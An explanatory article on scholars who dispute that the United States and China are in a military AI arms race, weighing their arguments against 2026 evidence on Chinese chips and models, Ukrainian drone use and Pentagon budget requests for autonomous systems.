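# Skeptics who dispute that a military AI arms race exists

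## The claim that states are in a military AI arms race

Officials, campaigners and journalists often say that the United States, China and other countries are in an arms race over military artificial intelligence (AI). Some security scholars reply that the phrase is wrong. Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding argued this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, Heather Roff in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019, and Paul Scharre in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2021. They all accept that military AI can do harm and that states are competing over it, but they dispute whether the competition amounts to an arms race.

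### What an arms race is

In an arms race, rivals build up their military power unusually fast, each in response to the other. Paul Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, names the two classic cases: the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, and the nuclear race between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Around 1900 Germany began building a battle fleet that could threaten Britain's. Britain answered with more and bigger battleships, and Germany enlarged its program. The Americans and the Soviets did much the same with bombs and missiles, until they had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them. Historians can count the ships and warheads and identify decisions in which one government reacted to the other. Scholars disagree about how fast a buildup must be to count as an arms race. Scharre uses a test that Michael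 Wallace proposed in 1979, based on growth in military spending.

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has uses across the whole economy. Scharre puts AI in this class, along with the internal combustion engine and computer networks.

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond. The term is broader than "arms race" because the other states may respond with something well short of a rapid build-up, such as finding an ally.

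### How the phrase spread

Scharre begins his account of the phrase in July 2015, when AI and robotics researchers released the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at a conference in Buenos Aires. The letter was about weapons that can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. The signatories expected such weapons to be feasible within years, and they placed the arms race in the future. They wrote that humanity could still choose whether to start one, but that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global race would be "virtually inevitable." They reasoned that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no expensive or scarce raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and the weapons would then reach the black market. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful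 human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) welcomed the letter and counted more than 3,000 researchers and other professionals among its signatories.

Within a few years, headlines were describing the race as already under way. In August 2017 *Wired* ran one saying that AI was fueling a "new global arms race" among superpowers, and *The Wall Street Journal* ran a similar one in March 2018. The next month Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a conference in Washington, "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it." He added that America's adversaries understood what machine learning could do for them and that it was time his own side did too. The defense news outlet C4ISRNET headlined its report *DoD Official: US Not Part of AI Arms Race* (2018), while the Center for Public Integrity chose *Pentagon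 official says America must join an arms race in weaponry*. Griffin's words allow both readings, which together make an argument for spending more, because they imply that others are racing and the United States should start.

In a 2020 article in *Wired*, Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief buyer of equipment, treated the race as a fact rather than a possibility, warning of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China." As Scharre reads the article, Roper asked for AI to be safe and effective, but his overriding message was to move faster.

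By January 2026 a US defense secretary could mention the race in passing. On January 9 Pete Hegseth, whose title is now Secretary of War, signed the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon. In this six-page memorandum Hegseth refers to "the AI arms race" once, in a paragraph telling program managers to buy systems with replaceable parts. The plain word "race" turns up four more times. Hegseth names no rival country and offers no evidence about what any rival is building, though the strategy has classified annexes that may contain some. The race serves as a premise, and the orders follow from it:

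- The newest commercial AI models should reach the troops within 30 days of their public release.
- Commanders should treat rules on testing and certification that slow down fielding as "blockers," and a monthly board may waive any requirement that is not in statute.
- The department should treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment," alignment being the degree to which an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

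Three days later, in a speech that the Department of War published as *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, Hegseth said that America's potential adversaries were running "a wartime arms race" while the United States had been holding a "peacetime science fair," which it would now end. Like Griffin, he described a race that America was late to join. This seems inconsistent with the memorandum, in which he writes that the military must build on America's lead.

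Campaigners against autonomous weapons have used the phrase "arms race" to argue for a ban, while advocates of faster adoption have used it to argue for speed. Companies that sell the technology have also used the wider story of an AI race. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article hostile to that story, the contractors Palantir and Scale AI invoked China while pressing for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large defense contracts in the same period.

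The phrase has also broadened in meaning. The researchers of 2015 feared a race in one kind of weapon. Hegseth's strategy covers nearly everything a military might do with AI, from managing battles to giving chatbots to three million staff. An objection to the broader usage may not apply to the narrower one.

### How common the phrase is

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried to measure this kind of talk in *Mainframes* (2020). Its researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters, the defense site Defense One and the journal *Foreign Affairs* for a "competition" frame, meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors. They sorted the uses by whether the writer was explaining the state of the world, motivating a change or criticizing the frame itself.

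The number of articles using the arms race frame grew over the period, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. Most uses were explanatory. Uses for motivation and critique increased, and both were more common in Defense One, which mixes opinion with news, than in Reuters. In the United States, the people most often linked to motivational uses came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, they came most often from the French and Russian governments.

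These figures cover more than the arms race frame, which is the habit of describing competition in AI as an arms race whether or not the description is accurate. They also include other kinds of competition, such as a "battle for talent" between two companies. *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to 7.9 million articles from 325 sources, of which about 125,000 mentioned AI, and found even this wider competition frame in only 1.3 percent of the AI articles from 2020. PR Newswire, which distributes corporate press releases, had the most uses of any source.

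Both counts are now old. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so the share in 2020 is a poor guide to the share today. Counting how people talk also can't establish whether they are right.

### The case that the race is real

An arms race requires each side to act because of the other, and there is decent evidence that Chinese strategists at least think this way. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines all 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 in China's largest academic database that have both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. Military officers, defense engineers, policy analysts and academics wrote most of them. Ninety mention the United States, and references to it outnumber those to all other countries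 combined.

The timing of China's interest also suggests a race. Chinese defense writers paid little attention to military AI until 2015, and their interest grew after two shocks. In late 2014 the US defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced the "Third Offset," a strategy that many Chinese writers read as a plan to use AI to keep America's military edge. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Wang Li, of the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, wrote in 2017 that the leading military powers expected the next arms race to be in intelligent systems, and that China urgently needed to catch up. Hu Xiaofeng, of the Chinese military's National Defence University, argued in 2016 that a country that fell behind in this field might never recover, because a war might not give it time to.

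The study's findings are close to what a believer in the arms race would predict, but they have limits as evidence. The articles are public and do not state official policy. People who write about military AI also tend to favor it, although two of the writers, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that hasty adoption could bring confusion and disorder. Much of the reaction was imitation, since the Chinese writers treated the United States as a model to learn from as well as a threat. Most importantly, the study covers what strategists wrote and not what governments built, which is what would make it an arms race.

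People who believe states are in a military AI arms race point to Ukraine as evidence of the pressure to build. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay by the technology investor and documentary director Charles Ferguson, presents this view well and at length, though it uses the phrase "arms race" only in its title. According to Ferguson, Ukraine makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. It carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025 and hit 180,000 Russian targets in May 2026, 12 percent more than in April. Drone and software makers work directly with front-line units and revise their products within weeks.

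Ferguson gives four reasons why AI will take over the control of such weapons:

1. No human staff can direct hundreds of thousands of weapons a day.
2. AI systems already beat people at navigating terrain, identifying targets and evading defenses.
3. An attack by 10,000 AI-enabled drones or hypersonic missiles would leave human defenders no time to react, so only an AI-enabled defense could meet it.
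4. Chips have become cheap enough to put AI in every drone, which then depends less on radio links that an enemy can jam.

The third reason matters most for the arms race claim because if one state automates its attacks, the other has to automate its defenses.

The evidence from Ukraine is weaker on AI than on drones. The strike counts come from Ukrainian officials and cover drone strikes, and Ferguson describes the drones as increasingly under AI control without saying how many are. Russia and Ukraine are also at war, whereas the classic arms races took place between states at peace. The speed at which Russia and Ukraine adapt therefore does not show that Washington and Beijing are adapting at a similar rate.

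Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars serve as testing grounds for military AI, because other militaries notice when a system proves itself in battle, and the know-how spreads. They point out that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge, and they judge it likely that such wars speed up the competition in military AI. They say they are judging only the direction of this effect, not its size.

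States may also pursue military AI because they fear losing a war without it. Ferguson believes that the United States lost its 2026 war with Iran, a war it should have won, because it had no large force of AI-enabled drones and no defense against Iran's. He also calls the outcome a stalemate at one point, so "lost" is a judgment. With tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day, he argues, the United States could have found far more of Iran's missile launchers, protected the Gulf's oil facilities and perhaps kept the Strait of Hormuz open. The Pentagon's December 2025 plan aimed for 300,000 drones by 2027, which he puts at about a twentieth of Ukraine's production. Nobody can check his counterfactual, but even a modest chance that the next war will depend on AI may be enough for a planner to act.

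Ferguson thinks the rivals could not agree to hold back. Drone designs, chips and open-source AI models are already widespread and easy to hide. Inspectors could not reliably verify what software a weapon runs, and every inspection would be a chance to spy. A government that showed restraint would therefore have to trust rivals it could not check. He expects superpower status to require investment on the scale of the American and Soviet nuclear programs. Ferguson discloses holdings in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, some of which would presumably profit from such spending. That is a reason to check his figures, but it does not refute his argument about verification.

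A more serious difficulty is that the America Ferguson describes is hardly racing. He says its military ignored the lessons of Ukraine for years and still buys expensive crewed ships and aircraft, and he thinks Europe has done no better. Griffin said something similar in 2018. If a state does little in response to its rival's buildup, the two are not yet in a race, though there may be a strong case for the state to start racing. Hegseth's memorandum is better evidence of an American response because it contains orders and deadlines, but the budgets, especially the 2027 request, are needed to judge how much money backs them.

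The three critiques dispute different parts of this claim. Roff denies that AI is a weapon, and therefore that states could have an arms race over it. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding deny that China is as strong a competitor as the arms race narrative suggests. Scharre accepts the rivalry and much of the danger, but argues that military spending on AI in 2021 was far too low to count as an arms race.

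## Two early objections: AI is not a weapon, and China's strength is exaggerated

### Roff on what AI is

Heather Roff had worked on autonomous weapons for years when she published "The frame problem: The AI 'arms race' isn't one" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019. She asks people who speak of an AI arms race to define AI first. In an interview with the Carnegie Council that year, she defined AI as a set of computing techniques for pursuing a goal, in a system that also has the means to reach it. That definition covers programs that sort photographs, plan deliveries or steer drones. She admitted that people disagree about where AI begins, since what she calls AI someone else may call "just plain old math." She said that half the time, the military and congressional leaders she talked to in Washington mistook AI for something else.

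Her article also proposes the term "AI +," because AI is usually one part of a larger system. In the interview, she gave the example of a program that tailors lessons to each child, which needs a good user interface, hardware and computing power as well as AI. "You can't just say AI," she concluded. A military drone likewise needs an airframe, a camera, a battery and perhaps a warhead. By this rule, anyone who claims that two countries are racing has to say what the AI is combined with. An analyst could investigate a race in AI-guided drones by counting drones, but would have no obvious way to investigate a race in "AI."

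*Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, by the magazine's editor, John Mecklin, quotes Roff's main claim that a competition running through whole economies as well as warfare "is not really an arms race." Roff adds that describing it in military terms could itself make conflict more likely. Mecklin comments that AI is many technologies, and that most of their uses are probably not military.

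Chris Demchak, a cyberspace scholar writing in the same issue, agreed with Roff that AI had not started a new arms race, but thought it was speeding up an older competition between the United States and a rising China. Demchak also thought that China's rise to the top in cyber technology could profoundly disrupt the existing global order.

Roff's examples of military AI are mostly routine, non-weapon uses. The Pentagon could use it to work through a backlog of security clearances, which then took about 16 months each, to plan logistics, or to predict when a vehicle will break down. But in the same interview she said that autonomous weapons already existed, and named Israel's Harpy and Harop. She could accept a well-tested weapon that a commander sends to attack tanks inside a marked area, but she would not field one that keeps learning in combat, and she wanted AI kept out of any decision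 to launch nuclear weapons. She accepts that states build weapons that use AI, but she objects to treating AI as a whole as a weapon.

### Does "general-purpose" mean "no arms race"?

The comparison with electricity predates Roff's work. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) places AI closer to the combustion engine or electricity than to any specific weapon. Scharre later quoted Roff and made the same comparison.

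The first objection is roughly that an arms race is a race in arms, and AI is a general-purpose technology rather than an arm, so there is no AI arms race. This conclusion follows if "AI arms race" means a race in AI as such. But many people use the phrase to mean a race in the weapons and other military systems that states build with AI, and the argument doesn't rule that out.

Naval history shows that a general-purpose technology can still be part of an arms race. Steam engines drove factories and railways long before they drove battleships, and nobody would have called steam a weapon. In November 1859 France launched *Gloire*, the first ironclad battleship, and Britain answered with warships whose hulls were entirely of iron. The term "arms race" dates from about then, when journalists used it for the competition between the two navies.

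Roff can fairly reply that people at the time spoke of a race in warships, not in steam. That supports "AI +" as a rule for making claims precise, but it doesn't support the flat statement in her title, because a precise claim about a race may turn out to be true.

The claim may also be hard to check. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, points out that a technology race has no measure as simple as a count of battleships or missiles, but it treats the competition between the United States and China as plainly real. The difficulty of measuring such a race is a reason to distrust confident answers, including the answer that there is no arms race.

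In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) develop the general-purpose argument by examining how electricity affected armed forces. (Jeffrey Ding also co-wrote the *Foreign Affairs* review.) They take three properties of general-purpose technologies from economics: these technologies keep improving, spread to many uses, and deliver their full benefits only when other technologies and organizations adapt to them. Factories, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they rebuilt their layout so that each machine had its own motor.

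Militaries were just as slow. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Radar, which rests on a discovery Heinrich Hertz made in 1888, became important in the Second World War. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow a similar path, with the largest effects arriving late and coming more from communications, intelligence, logistics and manufacturing than from weapons. They cite the arms race narrative as an example of treating AI as a narrow invention, like nuclear weapons or the aircraft carrier.

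They also argue that a military cannot gain the lead in such a technology through spending if the civilian economy behind it is weak. Before the First World War, Russia's armed forces funded electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than any other customer in the country, but they still lagged far behind Britain's. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had twenty-five telephones, and the Germans had access to detailed Russian messages and captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. Russia did much better with submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills, and some of its classes matched the best foreign ones.

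If Ding and Dafoe are right, an arms race in AI as a whole would be a poor strategy, since the winner would be whichever country had the stronger civilian industry. But their comparison of AI to electricity also supports those who see an arms race. The submarine was a narrow weapon that depended on electric propulsion, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet of them. States could build up submarines quickly while electricity took decades to spread through the rest of their forces. Autonomous drones may be to AI what submarines were to electricity. Ding and Dafoe warn, however, that electricity is a single case, and that AI differs from it in important ways, such as the autonomy of some AI systems.

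Scholars disagree about this less than the titles of their articles suggest. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology. A footnote adds that they also agree it could include an arms race in military applications, and Scharre co-wrote one of the three works cited there. Hatz selected works that use the nuclear comparison, so her review doesn't cover security scholars in general, and she reports agreement only that a military AI arms race could exist, not that it does. Still, Scharre's place in that footnote suggests that whether AI competition is an arms race and whether there is an arms race in military AI are separate questions, which the same person can answer differently.

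Elsa Kania had made a similar argument in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018). She wanted to reframe the debate, but she wrote that there was "clearly" military competition among the United States, China and Russia. Her evidence included Project Maven, a Pentagon team that had begun to use algorithms in the fight against the Islamic State. Whether this competition is fast enough to count as an arms race depends on what states buy and how quickly, not on the nature of AI.

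### The review of *AI Superpowers*

Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding instead asked how strong the supposed rival, China, was. Their November 2018 essay in *Foreign Affairs* reviewed *AI Superpowers* by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had led Google China. Lee argued that China would soon match or overtake the United States in AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google's parent company, had gone further in 2017, predicting that China would catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030.

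Part of Lee's case was that data had become more important than top researchers, and that China was the "Saudi Arabia of data." Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, accept that China has more data. It had more internet users than the United States and Europe combined, and apps such as WeChat recorded their payments, tax filings and doctors' appointments. But the reviewers dispute the comparison with oil. Oil is useful for almost anything that needs fuel, whereas a data set helps mainly with questions about its own subject. Records of what Chinese readers click on, for example, help predict their next clicks. The reviewers do not see how that would shift the military balance, and they note that Lee mostly does not address the point. They allow one exception, facial recognition from street cameras, which is of obvious interest to a government. They also report that WeChat's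 owner, Tencent, struggled to combine the data its own departments held.

Lee also believed that most of the hard research was over. He attributed recent progress to a single breakthrough, deep learning (the training of many-layered networks loosely inspired by the brain), and thought engineers and entrepreneurs now only had to apply it. That would favor China, which had plenty of both. The reviewers answered that the ideas behind deep learning were decades old, and that progress had come from many small and medium-sized innovations, helped by faster hardware and larger data sets. They saw no sign that these innovations were ending, so America's lead in research would still matter.

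Finally, the review disputes Lee's faith in Chinese state planning. Other analysts had cited China's $150 billion semiconductor fund as proof of its advantage in building strategic industries. According to the review, the fund had invested only $12 billion since its creation in 2014, while Samsung alone had spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017. Large Chinese science projects had also sometimes diverted money from good laboratories to well-connected ones. These figures date from 2018 and don't indicate what China spends now.

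Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding should count as skeptics about the size of the threat from China, but they never argue that no race exists. They feared that exaggerating the threat would make a race worse. They write that Lee is right to caution against "intense arms race dynamics," but complain that his book, by being so generous about China's strength, feeds the zero-sum thinking he warns against. They still wanted the United States to respond to China by funding basic research and stopping illicit transfers of technology.

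### How strong China is in 2026

Schmidt's forecast has failed so far. China did not have the better models in 2025, and American companies still lead in late 2026. The size of their lead differs greatly between chips and models.

The gap is widest in chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes, and concludes that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia and is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Somala and Bye write for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch's November study, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent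 of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye expect the Chinese center to stay far behind until at least 2028.

One figure compares two companies and the other compares two sites, so neither measures China as a whole. Chinese developers have also had access to Nvidia chips. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a technology commentary, describes how they smuggled some into China and rented others in data centers just across the border. They also trained their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

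With that help they came close. In June, The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* put the best open Chinese models three to six months behind the leading American systems, and cited an Epoch AI estimate of about seven. That summer the host of the Stanford FSI podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* called the new Chinese models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 very impressive. The gap may now be growing. According to Parekh, Washington and the American laboratories moved in November to cut off the smuggled chips, the rented chips and the model outputs at once. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

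The 2018 reviewers have a mixed record. They were right to doubt that China's mass of consumer data would be decisive. The data that Parekh credits with keeping Chinese laboratories close were the outputs of American models, not the payments and clicks Lee had in mind. The reviewers were also right that research would continue to matter, and right to doubt that state money would quickly give China a leading chip industry. But they doubted it because Chinese government plans usually under-deliver, while Epoch AI's researchers attribute much of China's lag in chips to American export controls, which Washington tightened sharply only from 2022. China might have done better without the controls.

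The review looks too dismissive of China's strength in AI models. It offers no forecast, so its error can't be measured exactly, but few readers would have come away expecting China to trail by only a few months. Lee said that China would match or overtake the United States. China has not overtaken it, but "match" was closer to the truth than his critics allowed.

Chips and model rankings may also be poor measures of who is ahead. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of the limits on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. In a later interview, Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal*, Ding argues that success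 in earlier industrial revolutions depended on how well engineers were connected to one another and to people in other fields. A country can build those connections well even if its models are some months old.

### A new missile gap?

Ben Vagle, a law student at Stanford, makes the skeptical case about China in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (2026). He argues that people who say China will win the AI race if the United States paces its AI development misread Beijing's capabilities. His title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

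People who disagree with the skeptics think falling behind in AI is more dangerous than falling behind in missiles was. In a *Washington Post* column, *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) quotes Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which sells autonomous systems to the military. In the Cold War, a country that fell behind could catch up by building missiles faster. Brose argues that each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the leading country may improve too quickly for anyone to catch up.

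The past two years are some evidence against the claim that China's strength is exaggerated, because Chinese laboratories stayed within months of the leaders on far less computing power. But the evidence is not strong, because they did so partly by learning from the leaders' own models, which is becoming harder, and AI does more of the research each year. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal lead in models would turn into military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. The Cipher Brief similarly argues that a lead of a few months means little to a military that needs years to adopt new technology.

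Nearly all of this evidence concerns commercial AI. CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* reports that the Chinese military plans to use AI to find weak points in an enemy's systems and guide precision strikes against them, but that these concepts are hard to carry out. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes problems that Chinese defense experts themselves see, and warns that even comparing the two militaries directly is difficult. The shortage of computing power probably matters most for training the largest models. It matters much less for drones if Charles Ferguson is right that the chips they need are now cheap enough to put in every one.

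If Vagle is right that China is well behind, the case for hurrying is weaker, but there could still be an arms race. Wallace's definition requires rivals with "roughly comparable" capabilities, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* says that the United States and China arguably meet this condition. A large enough gap would rule out a race under that definition, but a smaller one can drive a race. The Chinese defense writers who urged their country to catch up did so because they thought it was behind. Fear of the missile gap, which did not exist, also helped to justify building more American missiles.

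## Scharre's spending test and the budgets of 2026

Paul Scharre's case against the phrase "AI arms race" rests mainly on military spending. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he argues that an arms race should show up in military budgets, and in 2021 he saw no sign of one there.

### Wallace's test

The test that Scharre applies comes from Wallace's 1979 article "Arms Races and Escalation," which sets four conditions:

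- Two or more states show "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in their military outlays.
- The growth comes from the rivalry itself and not from unrelated domestic forces.
- The rivals' foreign and defense policies depend heavily on each other.
- Their capabilities are "roughly comparable."

Scharre reports that military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but by more than 10 percent, and sometimes 20 to 25 percent, in an arms race. A budget doubles in about fourteen years at 5 percent growth, seven years at 10 percent, and three years at 25 percent. By this definition, a state that buys new technology in response to a rival is not in an arms race as long as its total spending grows at an ordinary rate.

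Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet the last two conditions, but he argues that AI fails the first. Bloomberg Government, which analyzes federal spending, had found about $5 billion of AI-related research and development in the Pentagon's fiscal 2020 budget, or roughly 0.7 percent of a total of more than $700 billion. Private companies were spending far more, but mostly not on weapons, so Scharre argues that including their money would make the word "arms" even less apt. He admits that such estimates are crude and limits his verdict to spending "at present."

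Other scholars' definitions, Scharre observes, mostly look for unusually rapid growth in either military spending or military forces. He tests only the spending.

### The adoption competition

Scharre has since repeated the argument with a slightly higher figure. In an interview with the Carnegie Council in about 2024, he said that the best independent estimates put AI at around 1 percent of the US military budget. He blamed inertia, since ships and aircraft take decades to build and each year's budget looks much like the last, with little room for anything new. The Pentagon also has to get AI from commercial companies, which its purchasing system was not designed to do. The share of the world's research and development spending that it controlled had fallen from 36 percent in 1960 to 3 percent by the time of the interview.

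In October 2025 Luisa Rodriguez of the podcast 80,000 Hours asked Scharre whether the two countries were racing to build AI into their militaries. He replied that they were certainly competing, but that it was "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense. He credited the figure of about 1 percent to Bloomberg's work and said the Pentagon had no good figure of its own. "That's not even a priority," he added. Judging by spending, the priority was the F-35 Joint Strike Fighter.

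Scharre calls the situation an "adoption competition," a contest over which military learns to use widely available AI best. He expects the US and Chinese militaries to have access to roughly the same technology because it spreads quickly. American laboratories might lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months, but he estimates that the US military is five years behind the best AI, perhaps ten, so a one-year lead doesn't help it. He thinks it is unclear which side has the advantage in adoption.

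Some of the obstacles he describes are cultural. The US Air Force prizes its pilots, so the people who fly its Reaper drones wear flight suits and sit in something like a cockpit on the ground. The Army uses nearly the same technology from the same manufacturer, but it gives the job to enlisted "operators." It adopted automated takeoff and landing earlier and has been more willing to let one person control several aircraft.

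The fullest recent evidence on this point comes from *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that uses autonomous drones as its test case. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, the defense industry and universities. He finds that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These tools greatly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran, but he judges that they neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights. Drones still need a lot of help from their pilots.

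Steckler blames a weakened industrial base, slow political and bureaucratic processes, and habits formed over decades of military superiority. He expects a total war with a country like China to remove most of these barriers, but warns that by then it might be too late. For instance, the United States would need substitutes for Chinese components to build autonomous drones in very large numbers, and those substitutes do not exist yet.

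All this supports Scharre's view that adoption is the bottleneck more strongly than his view that there is no arms race. Two militaries that hurried to adopt the same technology, each because of the other, could still be in an arms race if they moved fast enough. The naval competition between Britain and Germany was a race because of how many battleships they built and how quickly. A government can also spend heavily on a technology that its forces are slow to use. Steckler's findings therefore provide little evidence about whether spending is growing abnormally, as Wallace's test requires.

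### A share is not a growth rate

Wallace's criterion is the growth of total military spending from year to year, whereas Scharre gives AI's share of the budget in a single year. A share of 0.7 percent is compatible with any rate of growth. The $5 billion for AI in 2020 could have been slightly more than the year before, or ten times as much.

If Scharre's own figures are right, AI's share of the budget rose from 0.7 percent in 2020 to about 1 percent a few years later, an increase of more than 40 percent while the budget was also growing. The estimates are too rough to conclude much from the difference. But "about 1 percent" sounds like stagnation, when it could just as well describe a fast increase from a low base.

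Total spending is a poor way to detect such an increase. Suppose a $700 billion budget is growing at a normal 5 percent. For AI alone to push that growth to 10 percent, AI spending would have to rise by $35 billion in one year, from $5 billion to $40 billion. If AI spending doubled, which would be remarkable for most military programs, it would add only 0.7 percentage points to the budget's growth. Total spending can also mislead in the opposite direction, since two rivals could pass Wallace's test by buying ships and artillery shells and hardly any AI.

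Scharre's figure is better read as evidence that military AI was not yet costly enough to resemble the classic arms races. He describes arms races as spirals in which states devote ever more of their wealth to weapons, often for little or no relative gain. A program that takes 0.7 percent of the defense budget can't impose that kind of burden, however fast it is growing.

Low spending on AI may be misleading, however. Governments paid for their battleships, while private companies pay for most AI. Scharre himself told Rodriguez that software is expensive to develop but costs almost nothing to copy. A military that installs a commercial model on millions of computers, or loads new targeting software onto drones it already owns, may gain a lot of capability for very little money, so its spending would understate the buildup. Drone budgets may instead overstate it, because most of the money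 may go to airframes, motors and batteries rather than AI.

### The request for fiscal 2027

The budget request that followed Scharre's October 2025 interview looks very different from the one he had in mind. In April 2026, the Trump administration asked for $1.5 trillion for defense in fiscal 2027, which began on October 1. The increase of about 42 percent over fiscal 2026 was far above the fastest growth Wallace associated with arms races.

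The request included a large increase for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon office that tests and buys drones and other autonomous systems. DAWG took over Replicator, a Biden-era program to acquire thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, the office received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon wanted $54.6 billion for it in 2027. That would be about 3.6 percent of the whole request. The increase equals about 5 percent of the 2026 defense budget, so unlike the $5 billion of 2020, it is large enough to show up in total spending.

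The officials who presented the plan did not say how much of the money was for AI. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said that DAWG was working with companies to test different systems and "orchestration tools for autonomy," software that coordinates many machines. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney said that most of the money would go to rapid innovation and new capabilities. The money falls under research and development, but Whitney pointed out that the Pentagon can also buy equipment with such funds. If a fifth of it went to software for autonomy, that would be about $11 billion, or 0.7 percent of $1.5 trillion, the same share that Scharre considered far too small in 2021. The share is five times as large if the drones count as well, as they should under Roff's rule that analysts name what the AI is combined with.

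Nearly all of the drone money also depended on a separate law. Only $1 billion of DAWG's $54.6 billion was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion was in a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve certain spending by a simple majority. Hurst, who called the request a "generational investment," said the Pentagon had put items in the package partly because it wanted a one-time increase and partly because it would have more freedom over when to commit the money.

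### What Congress has done with it

By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither the package nor a full-year defense budget. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen," according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026). He thought a much smaller bill might still pass, to cover the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget.

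The committees that write the regular spending bills have proposed far less money for DAWG than the administration did. Insinna (2026) reports in *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* that the House bill gives it $1 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion, probably on top of the $1 billion in the regular request.

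| Version of DAWG's budget | Amount | Share of the defense total |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million | 0.02 percent |
| 2027 request, in full | $54.6 billion | 3.6 percent |
| 2027 request, without reconciliation | $1 billion | 0.09 percent |
| House committee's bill, June 2026 | $1 billion | 0.1 percent |
| Senate committee's bill, November 2026 | $3 billion extra | 0.3 to 0.4 percent |

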